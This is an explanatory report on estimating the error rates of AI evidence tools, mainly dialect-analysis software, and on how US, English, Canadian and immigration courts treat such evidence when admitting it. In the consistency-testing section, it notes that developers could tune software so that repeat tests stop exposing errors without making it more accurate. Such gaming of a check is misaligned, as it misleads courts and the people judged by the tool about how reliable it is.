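Colin Begg and Robert Greenes devised the standard correction. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, 900 told the truth, and the software contradicted 135 of them and 85 of the other 100. Suppose the office investigates 88 of the 220 people the software contradicted but only 52 of the 780 it supported.

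| | Contradicted | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 220 | 780 |
| Investigated | 88 | 52 |
| Found truthful | 54 | 51 |
| Found untruthful | 34 | 1 |
| Multiply by | 2.5 | 15 |
| Truthful, scaled up | 135 | 765 |
| Untruthful, scaled up | 85 | 15 |

Among the people investigated, the software caught 34 of 35 false claims (97%) and contradicted 54 of 105 truthful people (51%). Both rates are too high. To account for the people the office did not investigate, the correction multiplies the contradicted cases by 220/88 and the supported cases by 780/52. The software then catches 85 of 100 false claims and contradicts 135 of 900 truthful people, which gives the true rates of 85% and 15%.

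The correction works only if, within each column, the people the office investigated resemble those it didn't. An officer who investigates supported applicants only when they seem evasive will probably find more false claims. If the officer found four among the 52 instead of one, the correction would scale them up to 60, and the software would seem to catch only 85 of 145 false claims, or 59%. Chance can distort the result almost as much, because the whole estimate of missed claims depends on one person. If the office had found two false claims among the 52, the share caught would have been 74%.

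No correction is possible if the office never investigates anyone whose claim the software supported. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* describes this as a common situation in medicine, where researchers usually confirm the disease only in people with at least one positive result. The office can still compare two programs with each other. Suppose it runs both on everyone and investigates each person whose claim either program contradicts. If it confirms 80 false claims that the first program caught and 60 that the second caught, the first catches a third more than the second. The total number of false claims is unknown, but it is the same for both programs, so it cancels out of the ratio.

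### Random audits

The simplest way to avoid this bias is to choose cases at random and then spend heavily on finding the truth about each one. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to use new cases. If a program may have seen the test cases in training, nobody can judge its accuracy from its answers to them, unless a small number of questions make up nearly all of its work. A transit company's chatbot may be an exception, because so many passengers ask what a monthly pass costs. Dialect software needs new recordings because no two applicants describe a picture in the same words and voice. BAMF has trained models on its own recordings, so it would need to audit the cases of people who applied after the latest training.

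Even a small audit is very informative if its cases are chosen truly at random. If an auditor finds no errors in 300 cases, the true error rate is probably below 1%, because a tool with a 1% error rate would get all 300 right only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). If the auditor instead finds 45 errors, the estimated error rate is 15%, give or take four percentage points.

The margin of error is wider for smaller groups. If 10% of claims are false, 300 random applicants would include only about 30 people with false claims, so the estimated share that the software misses could easily be off by ten points. An office that mainly wants to know how often a contradiction is wrong could select more of the applicants whom the software contradicted. Auditing 150 of them would estimate that rate to within about eight points, compared with about twelve for a plain sample of 300, which would include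 only about 66 of them. The office can still work out the overall rates by scaling each group's results up to its full size, as in the Begg and Greenes correction, because the lottery ensures that the people investigated in each group resemble the rest.

For each person, an auditor might look for school records, the files of relatives who have already proved their identity, and former neighbours who now live elsewhere. A linguist who has not seen the software's report would also need to interview the applicant at length. The auditor can't ask the government the applicant says she is fleeing, because that could endanger the applicant's family. If this cost €5,000 per person, which is a guess, auditing 300 people would cost €1.5 million, or about €18 for each time BAMF has used the software since the start of 2022.

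Some people's origins will remain unknown even after this effort. Suppose the auditor finds the truth for 240 of the 300, and the software was wrong about 24 of them. The error rate among those 240 is 10%, but the other 60 probably include many people with complicated lives, who are the hardest to classify. The error rate for all 300 could be anywhere from 8%, if the software was right about all 60, to 28%, if it was wrong about all of them. An honest auditor would report the whole range, which narrows with each extra case resolved.

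### Stretching a small audit with machine answers

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a few true answers that are hard to obtain with many machine answers that are easy to produce. An office could get the machine answers from a second dialect program. Suppose the second program disagrees with the first on 20% of one year's 20,000 recordings. In a random audit of 300 people, the first program is wrong in 45 cases (15%), and the two programs disagree in 66 (22%).

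The audit therefore contained slightly more disagreements than the year as a whole, presumably by chance. Since disagreements are more common where the first program is wrong, the audit probably contained slightly too many errors as well. The method adjusts for this:

estimated error rate = error rate in the audit + w × (disagreement in all cases − disagreement in the audit)

The weight w depends on how well disagreement predicts error. If the programs disagreed about 36 of the 45 people the first program got wrong, the best weight is about ½, and the estimate becomes 15% + ½ × (20% − 22%) = 14%. The margin of error shrinks from 4.0 points to 3.3, the same reduction the office would get by auditing about 160 more people.

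The second program doesn't have to be good, and it may share errors with the first. If it is useless, the best weight for its answers is close to zero, and the office is left with its ordinary audit. This makes the method much safer than a latent class model. But the method still depends on choosing the 300 applicants by lottery. If they are the applicants whose papers turned up later, the second program's answers will make a biased estimate look more precise.

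Shanmugam and colleagues need even fewer true answers. They combine several programs' scores on a large set of cases, only a few of which are labelled with the true answer. If we plot one program's scores against another's, the cases tend to form clusters, one for each true answer. The labelled cases show which answer each cluster corresponds to, and the method then estimates how often each program misclassifies a case.

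Researchers tested a method that estimates accuracy from a few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones, using data that included hospital records, online comments, molecules and news articles. On yes-or-no tasks with 20 labelled cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones, its estimates were off by an average of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for the next best method. With 20 labels, the error was 5.6 times smaller than with the labels alone, but with 100 labels it was only 1.6 times smaller.

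These results are impressive, and almost any office could investigate 20 cases. But the labelled and unlabelled cases must come from the same population, as Shanmugam and colleagues acknowledge, and the clouds must be separate enough to find. People from Daraa in Syria and from the Jordanian side of the border would produce nearly the same scores, so they would form a single cloud that 20 labels couldn't divide.

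### Recording the same speaker twice

An office can also check whether its software gives consistent answers. Suppose 200 applicants each describe a picture twice, a week apart, and the software names a different dialect the second time for 30 of them. It was then wrong at least once about each of those 30, so it made at least 30 errors in 400 recordings. That is an error rate of at least 7.5%, and the true rate could be much higher.

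A few of the 30 may really have spoken differently, for example by shifting towards an interpreter's accent. One of the two reports would still have misled an officer who wanted to know where they grew up.

The two recordings should differ in things that ought not to matter, such as the telephone, the picture and the time of day. If both calls came from the same phone, software that had learned to recognise phone networks would pass. It would also pass if it called the woman from Damascus "Gulf" both times, because the test checks only whether the two answers match.

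To test software that reads text, the office could have two interpreters translate the same statement and compare the credibility scores the software gives the two translations. It could also test the software with opposite statements. Gorbett and colleagues gave language models pairs such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72" and asked about each statement separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if two models each accept both, they share an error. The office can detect these errors without knowing which statement is true.

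They then compared these proven errors with the actual errors. On three of the data sets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that pairs of models accepted together were false. From contradictions alone, they could prove only that at least 2% to 11% were false. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, so there was no contradiction.

Contradictions became even less informative for classifiers that Gorbett and colleagues had trained on both halves of each pair. Such training makes a system's answers more consistent, so its remaining errors seldom produce contradictions. A company that tunes its software until two recordings always give the same result could therefore remove these signs of error without making the software more accurate. A consistency test is most informative when the developers didn't know anyone would run it.

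### What a court may conclude from each method

| Method | What has to be true | What a court may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with past decisions | The decisions are right, and officers made them without seeing the tool's answer | Otherwise, only how often officers and the tool agreed |
| Disagreement between two tools | Both answered the same question about the same people | Their error rates add up to at least the share on which they differ |
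| Latent class model | The tools' errors are independent, and each tool's error rates are the same in every population | An estimate of each error rate, probably too low if the tools share errors |
| Corrected selective checks | For each answer the tool gives, the people checked resemble those left out | Estimated error rates, but nothing about missed cases if nobody checked the people the tool cleared |
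| Random audit | A lottery chose the cases, and auditors found the truth about nearly all of them | An error rate with a margin, for that population and version of the tool |
| Prediction-powered inference | The same as for a random audit | The same as for a random audit, usually with a narrower margin |
| A few labels and a model of several tools' scores | Labelled and unlabelled cases come from one population, and the scores separate the true answers | An estimated error rate, which depends on the model being right |
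| Consistency test | Each person has one right answer | A minimum error rate if the answers change, and nothing about accuracy if they don't |

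## What must be shown about error rates before a court admits the evidence?

A court can draw the conclusions in that table only if it admits the evidence. In a US jury trial, the judge decides whether to admit it before the jurors hear about it. She only has to decide whether the software's method is reliable enough for the jury to hear the result, not whether the software was right about the defendant. Federal judges have considered the error rate in that decision since 1993. But no rule sets a maximum error rate, and judges have often admitted methods whose error rate nobody had measured.

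### From Frye to Kumho Tire

American law on this question started with a test of truthfulness. At James Frye's 1922 murder trial in Washington, his lawyers wanted the jury to hear from the psychologist William Marston, who had measured Frye's blood pressure during questioning and concluded that he was truthfully denying the crime. The judge refused, and in *Frye v. United States* (1923) the appeals court agreed, because a scientific technique needed "general acceptance" among specialists in its field, and physiologists and psychologists had not accepted this one.

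Under the Frye test, a judge trusts specialists to have examined a method's error rates instead of examining them herself. That works if the specialists test their methods. The result also depends on who counts as a specialist, since polygraph examiners generally accept the polygraph and many psychologists don't. New York and California state courts still use versions of the test.

The federal courts abandoned the Frye test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The families of two boys with serious birth defects had sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy. Lower courts excluded their experts, who had reanalysed published studies in a way that other scientists did not generally accept. The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced the test. Judges should now consider whether anyone has tested the theory, whether it has been peer reviewed,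 its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and, as under Frye, whether specialists accept it.

To illustrate the error rate, the Court cited a 1989 appeal about voice spectrograms, which are charts of sound that examiners compared by eye to decide whether two recordings came from the same speaker. The appeal judges had looked at studies of how often examiners were wrong. Researchers could measure this because they had recorded the speakers themselves and knew who was speaking in each recording.

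*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended *Daubert* to experts who rely on experience. A tyre had blown out on a minivan, and an engineer who had examined it by sight and touch blamed a defect. The Supreme Court held that judges must check the reliability of all expert testimony, and that it may be appropriate to ask how often an engineer's experience-based method has produced wrong results. So a linguist who judges origin by ear can't avoid the question by calling the work a skill. But the Court also let judges decide which *Daubert* factors suit the case, and a judge may conclude that the error rate isn't one of them.

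### What "known or potential rate of error" requires

The Court wrote in Daubert that a judge "ordinarily should consider" a technique's "known or potential rate of error," which is weaker than requiring the technique to have one. Because the rate may be only "potential," a judge can also admit a method that nobody has fully measured, if an expert can estimate how often it goes wrong.

The Court did not specify whether it meant false positives or false negatives, or whether the rate should describe the method in general, the particular examiner or cases like the one at trial. These choices matter a lot for dialect software. The German program DIAS is probably much better at recognising Moroccans than Yemenis, so an expert who truthfully reported that it is 85% correct overall could mislead a court deciding a Yemeni's case.

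A December 2023 amendment to Rule 702 clarified the judge's duty. The party offering an expert must now show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, many courts had been treating these requirements as questions of weight for the jury. In its note on the amendment, the committee also wrote that judges in forensic cases should, "where possible", receive an estimate of the method's error rate, so a method without one might still be admitted.

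The "more likely than not" standard applies to the reliability of the method, not to the truth of the result. In the earlier example, where 900 of 1,000 applicants were truthful, most of the people the software contradicted were telling the truth. A judge could still find the method reliable and admit such a result. The jury would then need both the error rate and the base rate to decide how much weight to give it.

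### Rulings without a known rate

Fingerprint examiners testified for most of a century before anyone ran a large study of their errors. In January 2002 Louis Pollak, a federal judge in Philadelphia, ruled in *United States v. Llera Plaza* that examiners could point out similarities between two prints but could not tell a jury that the prints matched. Nobody had properly tested the method, and its error rate was in dispute.

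The government asked Pollak to reconsider and submitted results from the FBI's internal tests, in which its examiners had made very few mistakes. A British fingerprint expert who testified for the defence thought the tests were far too easy. "If I gave my experts these tests, they'd fall about laughing," he said. Pollak accepted much of this criticism but reversed his ruling in March, partly because he had seen no evidence that FBI examiners made an unacceptable number of errors. He was now counting the lack of good data against the defendants, after counting it against the prosecutors in January.

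In *United States v. Mitchell* (2004), a federal appeals court acknowledged that nobody had precisely measured the error rate of fingerprint identification. It thought the rate must be very low, since few false matches had come to light even though defendants had every reason to look for them. That same spring, the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The mistake came to light because the Spanish police, working on the same print, disagreed and found the man who had left it. Without their work, the FBI's match might well have been counted as correct.

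In *United States v. Semrau* (2012), an appeals court upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude brain scans offered as evidence of truthfulness, partly because the method had no known error rates outside the laboratory. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist on trial for defrauding public health insurance, had paid a company to scan his brain while he answered questions about his billing. One scan suggested that he was lying. The company's founder blamed tiredness, scanned him again and concluded that he was telling the truth. The founder cited laboratory studies with accuracy between 86% and 97%, but the court noted that the people in those studies were between 18 and 50 years old, while Semrau was 63. Semrau also knew that a bad result would not hurt him, because the prosecutors didn't know about the scans.

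Familiarity partly explains the difference between these outcomes. Courts had relied on fingerprints for decades, so judges treated the missing error rate as a gap in a sound method, but with brain scans they treated it as a reason to doubt the method itself. Still, the Semrau court's reasoning would suit most software that judges people, because the court compared the test conditions with the real ones instead of accepting a general accuracy figure.

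Judges can also admit part of a conclusion. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court considered the firearms studies whose inconclusive answers are much debated. It held that an examiner could tell the jury that bullets were consistent with the defendant's gun but could not state without qualification that they came from it.

### Whether an unknown rate should keep evidence out

Supporters of exclusion argue that jurors can't weigh a result if nobody knows how often the method is wrong. Suppose there was a 10% chance that a man's claimed origin was false before a program contradicted it. The program's error rate could be anywhere between 5% and 45%. At 5%, the likelihood ratio is 19 and the chance that the claim is false rises to 68%. At 45%, the ratio is 1.2 and the chance rises only to about 12%. An expert who says that the result "supports" the conclusion that the claim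 is false is right in both cases, but the jurors don't know whether to be fairly sure of that conclusion or to ignore the result.

The usual argument against a strict rule on error rates comes from Daubert, in which the Supreme Court called cross-examination and contrary evidence the proper ways to attack "shaky but admissible evidence". Juries hear from eyewitnesses every day without learning how often that witness's memory is wrong. A strict rule would also sometimes hurt the accused, since the defendants wanted the tests admitted in both Frye and Semrau. And if several weak pieces of evidence point the same way, excluding each of them would throw away useful information.

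Relying on cross-examination is convincing for eyewitnesses, because a lawyer can ask about the lighting, the distance and how long they looked. Jurors also know from experience that people misremember faces, even if they underestimate how often. They have no such experience of dialect models. A lawyer who asks how often an untested program is wrong will hear "we don't know", which doesn't tell jurors how much to discount the result. Cross-examination works much better on a program that somebody has tested, because the lawyer can ask who was in the test.

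Exclusion also gives the seller a reason to test the tool. The company behind Cybercheck, for example, had little reason to test its software while courts were admitting its reports. This argument is weaker for a lie detector, because even a well-funded study could not assemble a good set of real suspects whose honesty is known. A strict rule might keep such a tool out permanently, though its makers could still offer laboratory studies and argue that the results carry over to real cases, as Semrau's expert tried to do.

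The 2023 amendment settled part of the disagreement in federal courts by requiring a judge to find the method reliable before admitting the evidence, instead of leaving reliability to the jury as a matter of weight. But she may still make that finding without an error rate, as the fingerprint judges did.

### Output without an expert

All of this applies to expert witnesses. A police officer who entered a photograph into a program is an ordinary witness, and Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply to his account of what the screen showed.

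Two other rules, 901 and 902(13), concern authenticity, which means that an item is what the party offering it says it is. Under Rule 901, that party can show that a computer process "produces an accurate result", and under Rule 902(13) a written certificate can replace the witness. Both rules normally require only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to agree that the item is authentic. A certificate can show that a printout came from the dialect program without showing that the program recognises dialects.

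The hearsay rule doesn't require evidence of error rates either. It generally bars the use of out-of-court statements to prove what they assert, but federal courts apply it only to statements by people. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man accused of illegally re-entering the United States said that the border patrol had arrested him on the Mexican side. Prosecutors used a Google Earth image in which the program had placed a pin at the agents' coordinates, north of the border. The appeals court held that the pin was not hearsay because a program had placed it, and that any doubts about its accuracy should be addressed under the authenticity rules.

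### Rule 707 as published in August 2025

After about two years of study, the committee proposed to close the gap with a new Rule 707. It decided against changing Rule 702 again because that rule had just been amended and applies to every kind of expert. The published draft covered "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert that would have fallen under Rule 702 if a human witness had given the same opinion. A court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments.

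The committee heard testimony in January 2026 and received more than 70 written comments, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Some commenters thought there was no problem to solve. One witness reported searching the case law and finding no example of anyone offering generative AI's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association answered that AI output was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both sides could be right, because the search covered generative AI, not face recognition, and published rulings leave out cases such as Francisco Arteaga's, in which the defendant pleads guilty before a jury sees the evidence.

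The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, approved of the rule's aim but argued that its text would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. The worry is understandable, since some lawyers might read a rule that lists the conditions for using a machine without an expert as permission to save the expert's fee.

Most commenters found "machine-generated" too broad because it could cover almost any computer output. Others wanted the rule to be separate from Rule 702, although the same program would then face different standards depending on whether an expert testified about it. Some would always require an expert to explain AI output to the court, while others thought that unbiased validation tests could be enough or that future systems might validate themselves.

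### The May 2026 redraft

The committee's new draft compromises on that last dispute. It keeps the four requirements of Rule 702 and adds that the party offering the output must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances" the court may rely on other proof, and the committee gives the example of convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate. But it expects that parties ordinarily won't be able to meet the standards without an expert.

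The draft also requires reasonable notice to the other side, so that it has a fair chance to respond. It replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", which the committee defines, following a 2020 statute, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Dialect software, face recognition and lie detectors would seem to fit. The draft drops the exemption for simple instruments, but the rule would not apply to facts that a court can accept as beyond reasonable dispute.

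In a note to the draft, the committee lists what a judge would usually consider. She would look at whether the training data represent the population in the case, and whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar enough to the case. She would also check what records the system keeps, whether others can reproduce the output, whether independent evaluators have tested the system, and whether the opponent has access to the system and knows enough about how it works.

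The note is strictest about systems that nobody can explain, such as neural networks that even their makers don't understand. In most cases a judge should find that the party offering such a system's output has not shown that the method is reliable. An expert can overcome this by describing how the system was trained and showing, for example through validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes. The error rate therefore matters much more than it does under Daubert, because a measured error rate would be the main way to get the output admitted.

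The expert may be needed only to satisfy the judge before the trial, so the jury may see the output with no expert to question. The committee suggests that the opponent could challenge the output with reports, data and its own expert, and that the judge should consider warning jurors that machines make errors. But if nobody has studied the program's errors, the opponent has no reports to use.

### A dialect report under the redraft

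Suppose US prosecutors charge a man with lying on an immigration form by claiming he grew up in Damascus. They want to show the jury a printout that reads "85% Gulf", from a program with the same public record as DIAS, and the judge applies the redraft.

| What the judge would consider | What the prosecutors could show |
|---|---|
| Do the training data represent people like the defendant? | How many recordings there are of each dialect, but not whether the speakers resemble him |
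| Has anyone validated the program in similar circumstances? | A rate of about 85%, from tests whose speakers nobody has described |
| Can others reproduce the output? | Yes, if the office kept the recording and the same version of the program |
| Have independent evaluators tested it? | One university has, but its full results were still unpublished in June 2026 |
| Does the opponent know how it works? | The general methods, but not how the program combines them or which starting shares it uses |

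The prosecutors could easily give notice and find an expert to explain i-vectors, and they could run the recording through the program again in front of the defence. These steps would show that the program gives the same result each time, but they wouldn't show that the man didn't grow up in Damascus.

To show that a program's error rate is low, the prosecution needs a figure that the rate probably does not exceed. Counting how often two versions of the program disagree gives only a minimum for the error rate. The defence could use this minimum, but it does not help the prosecution, because the true rate might be far higher.

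A random audit would give the prosecutors a maximum error rate, which was 28% in the earlier example of 300 applicants. If errors were equally common among true and false claims, the likelihood ratio of a contradiction would be at least 2.6, and as high as 11.5 if the program was right about every unresolved case. The prosecutors could honestly offer that range, after allowing for chance in the choice of 300 people. The judge would have to decide whether 28% is a "low rate of error", because the draft contains no number.

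The best route would be a known-answer test on people who grew up in Damascus, Amman and the Gulf, including some who moved as children. This would be expensive but possible. The makers of a program that scores honesty could not run such a test on real defendants. They would have to persuade the judge that volunteers who lie about a mock theft are similar enough to a man facing prison, which would be difficult after Semrau.

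### The decision to wait

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the redraft for comment. Its members agreed that the changes were large enough to need another round of comment, but they first wanted technology experts to examine the text in the autumn and help them decide whether a rule was necessary. Judge James Dever, who chairs the committee above theirs, suggested consulting the experts. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, described the decision as an agreement to "dramatically delay action".

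The committee also held back a separate draft, Rule 901(c), on deepfakes, which are convincing fakes made by AI. Anyone who challenged a recording as a deepfake would first need evidence that it might be one. The other side would then have to show that it was more likely than not genuine. The committee saw little urgency because only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had ever faced such a challenge. That figure is hard to interpret because it leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI and Meta had both warned of the difficulty of spotting deepfakes in US courts.

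The committee arranged its October meeting in Boston, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, by Lawyers for Civil Justice, which mostly represents companies and their defense lawyers, describes that month's planned symposium as a chance to evaluate whether either rule is needed and, if so, how to write one that stays workable as the technology changes.

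Law360 has reported that officials are close to shelving the project. It lists the main obstacles as the burden on litigators, the slowness of rulemaking compared with the technology, and the difficulty of defining AI. Federal rule changes usually take more than two years from publication to taking effect, so even a new draft published by the committee in August 2027 would probably not apply before December 2029.

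For now, a judge who doubts an AI result that comes without an expert can still use Rule 403, which lets her exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. She may also decide that the officer reading from the screen is giving expert testimony and apply Rule 702, though another judge might apply neither rule.

### Treating AI statements as hearsay

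The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes widening the definition of hearsay to cover statements by AI, rather than creating a new reliability test. Under his proposal, whose abstract appears on Legal Theory Blog, a police officer could not testify that ChatGPT named the defendant, just as he could not testify that an absent stranger did. Courts would still admit some AI statements, because the hearsay rules have many exceptions.

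The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules thinks that hearsay law fits machines badly, since its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. That objection doesn't seem decisive, because judges have long used the hearsay exceptions to decide which statements by dead people are trustworthy enough to use, even though dead people can't be cross-examined either.

A more serious difficulty is who bears the burden of proof. Under Rule 707, the party offering the output would have to show that the method is reliable. Under the hearsay exceptions for business and public records, an office's routine records generally come in unless the opponent shows that they are untrustworthy. Prosecutors face limits on using public records against a defendant, but an immigration office's dialect reports might qualify in a civil case. When nobody knows a program's error rate, whoever has to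 prove something about it will usually lose. So unless those exceptions also changed, the new definition would keep out the officer's story about ChatGPT but might let in a routine printout from untested software.

### England and Wales

England and Wales have no Daubert test. Criminal courts there admit expert evidence if it helps jurors with something outside their own knowledge and has a sufficiently reliable scientific basis. In 2011 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended a statutory reliability test. The government declined, partly because of the cost of extra hearings. Since 2014 court directions have instead listed factors for judges to consider, including the quality of the expert's data and whether the expert has properly allowed for the margin of uncertainty in a method's results.

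In *R v Atkins* (2009), the Court of Appeal allowed an expert to give facial comparison evidence without a known error rate. He had compared a suspect's face with security footage and placed his conclusion on a scale of support, although no database existed to show how common the features were. The court held that this was acceptable as long as the jury understood that the conclusion was his opinion based on experience, not a statistical result. After 2023, a US federal judge would at least have had to find the method more likely than not reliable before admitting the evidence.

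English courts also presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Post Office relied on this presumption when it prosecuted hundreds of branch managers over shortfalls in its Horizon accounting system, many of which were caused by faults in the software. The managers could hardly prove a fault because they couldn't examine the system's records. The Ministry of Justice called for evidence on the presumption in 2025. For dialect software, the presumption would not establish accuracy, because a program can run exactly as designed and still classify a woman from Damascus as a Gulf speaker.

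### Canada

Canadian judges decide whether to admit expert opinion under *R v Mohan* (1994), which requires the opinion to be relevant and necessary and the expert to be properly qualified. For new science they also assess reliability, and the Supreme Court of Canada used the Daubert factors to do so in *R v J.-L.J.* (2000). The defence in that case wanted a psychiatrist to testify, partly on the basis of a test of sexual arousal, that the accused did not fit the profile of someone who would abuse children. The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the testimony, partly because the test missed many known offenders.

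As of June 2026, Canada had no single set of rules governing AI, either generally or in criminal cases, according to the University of Oxford's *AI Justice Atlas* (2026). In October the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, released guidance on digital evidence and new guidelines on judges' own use of AI. The evidence guidance includes checklists (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). It isn't binding and creates no new law.

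In *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026), the criminal lawyer Kyla Lee summarises the Council's checklists. When a party openly relies on AI, judges should treat its output much like expert evidence and consider whether specialists accept the tool, whether a witness can explain and test its method, and whether its error rates are known. For face or voice recognition, they should look for evidence of reliability, known biases and independent validation. The Council also warns that technology can seem more precise than it is, and suggests that judges could warn the jury or limit how a party uses the result.

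The Council recommends the same caution towards software that detects deepfakes. A detector's result may help with screening, but a party who relies on it should have an expert explain its method and error rates. A judge who follows the guidance would therefore not accept an untested detector's result on whether a video was made by AI.

Ontario is preparing binding rules on AI-generated evidence in civil cases. The draft would let a court require a party to identify the AI system it used, along with its training data, inputs and prompts, and to provide evidence that the system is valid and reliable. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that the committee behind the draft was most concerned about two kinds of bias: unrepresentative samples and unlawful discrimination.

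Parties would not have to reveal their prompts, which may disclose their legal strategy, but a judge could refuse the evidence if they didn't. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee, gives the example of asking an AI to compare either a worker's productivity or the worker's *lack* of productivity with that of colleagues. The answers would differ materially even if the software and the records were the same, so an error rate measured with the first question would be a poor guide to the second.

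## What standards apply in asylum and immigration cases?

US courts screen expert evidence largely to protect jurors, and asylum cases have no jury. An official decides the claim first. If she refuses it, a specialist judge usually hears the appeal and decides the facts. These judges admit almost anything relevant, so a party who objects to a dialect report mostly has to argue that it deserves little weight.

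### What immigration judges admit

A British tribunal may receive evidence that a court of law would exclude. In the UK Supreme Court's *Secretary of State for Home Department v MN and KY* (2014), Lord Carnwath concluded from this that the parties can generally argue about the relevance and weight of evidence but not its admissibility.

In US immigration courts, evidence must be probative, meaning it helps to prove something that matters in the case, and its use must be fundamentally fair. The Board of Immigration Appeals, the Justice Department body that hears appeals from these courts, repeated this test in *Matter of D-J-L-* (2026). Rule 702 and the other federal rules of evidence serve only as guidance. In 2015 the Board corrected a judge who had suggested that an applicant must qualify as an expert before describing the psychological effect of his own experiences.

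In *Matter of J-G-T-* (2020), the Board of Immigration Appeals reasoned that screening out unreliable expert testimony matters less when a judge, rather than a jury, decides the facts. The applicant, a Mexican student, said that he had secretly recorded religious leaders in Iran and that Iranian agents had pursued him to Mexico. An expert on Latin America testified that Iran would try to punish him there, but conceded that Iran's assassinations abroad were not his "full area of expertise". The immigration judge gave the testimony significant weight and granted asylum. The Board agreed that the judge could hear the testimony, but sent the case back because he had not found that the expert's opinion had a reliable factual basis.

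In 2026, the Board of Immigration Appeals held in *Matter of G-M-I-* that anecdotal or inaccurate data significantly undercut an expert's opinion. In *Matter of D-J-L-*, also from 2026, it held that a judge had relied too heavily on a witness who had once called for an end to all deportations to Haiti.

An applicant could use these rulings to argue that nobody had shown a reliable factual basis for the percentages in a dialect printout. She could also argue that admitting the printout would be unfair. *Evidence* (2018), a set of training slides for immigration judges from the Executive Office for Immigration Review, connects fairness with reliability as well as with notice and a chance to respond. But the judge would have no list of questions like the one in the draft Rule 707, and no clear duty to ask for an error rate.

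### Why refugees need less proof

In most civil cases, a party has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. Refugees need to prove less about the danger they face. In *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a fear of persecution can be "well-founded" even if persecution probably won't happen, and gave the example of a 10% chance of being shot or tortured. British judges ask whether there is a "reasonable degree of likelihood" of persecution.

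The main reason is that one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. If an office wrongly accepts a claim, somebody gets a residence permit she should not have. If it wrongly refuses one, she may be killed. Suppose p is the chance that a claim is true, and a wrong refusal is k times as bad as a wrong acceptance. Accepting the claim then does less expected harm if:

p > 1 ÷ (1 + k)

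If the mistakes are equally bad, k is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If a wrong refusal is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. Judges don't use this formula, but it shows why they might accept a claim that is probably false.

Countries differ on whether the lower standard also covers past and present facts, such as where an applicant comes from. British tribunals traditionally applied it to these facts too, but in 2022 Parliament raised the standard for some of them to "more likely than not". Manzotti describes that higher standard as the usual one in refugee cases.

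The choice affects what a dialect report can justify. The table uses the imaginary software described earlier, which correctly classifies 85% of true claims and 85% of false ones.

| Truthful people among 1,000 applicants | Chance that a contradicted claim is true | More likely true than not? | Above 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 61% | Yes | Yes |
| 500 | 15% | No | Yes |
| 200 | 4% | No | No |

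In the middle row, an officer with no other evidence would reject the claimed origin under the ordinary standard but accept it under a 10% standard. In the top row, she would accept it under either. The chance that the claimed origin is true would fall below 10% in the top row only if the software were wrong less than about 1.2% of the time.

### The tribunal's guidance on Sprakab

In 2007 a woman claimed asylum in Britain as a Bajuni, a member of a persecuted minority from islands off southern Somalia. Sprakab, the Swedish language analysis company, interviewed her by telephone and concluded that she came from Kenya. Three Upper Tribunal judges heard her appeal, *RB v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2010), and used it to give general guidance on Sprakab's reports.

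Sprakab wrote four reports on the woman, three of them about the same half-hour recording. The last two concluded that she spoke the Swahili of the Kenyan coast and was trying to sound Bajuni. Margaret Kumbuka, a Swahili specialist instructed by the woman's lawyers, thought her client was a Somali Bajuni. But Kumbuka had not recorded her main interview with the woman and died shortly before the hearing.

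After the hearing, the judges learned of a critique by Derek Nurse, an emeritus professor who had studied about 50 of Sprakab's reports on Bajuni claims. He thought it unwise to base any legal decision on them. The judges said this did not change their view of Sprakab, because nothing showed that its opinions in those cases were in fact wrong and because Nurse had looked only at reports that went against the applicant.

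Meeting the first objection was hardly possible, because in most such cases nobody knew where the applicant really came from. The second is fairer, since nobody can work out a method's overall accuracy from its rejections alone. But wrongful rejection is the mistake refugee law aims above all to avoid, and a method can make many of them even if its favourable reports are nearly always right.

The judges also accepted that Sprakab was not biased, because it supported most applicants (about 60%, according to its manager). But that rate alone doesn't rule out bias. If 90% of the people Sprakab analysed were telling the truth, a 60% support rate would mean that it failed to support at least a third of the truthful ones.

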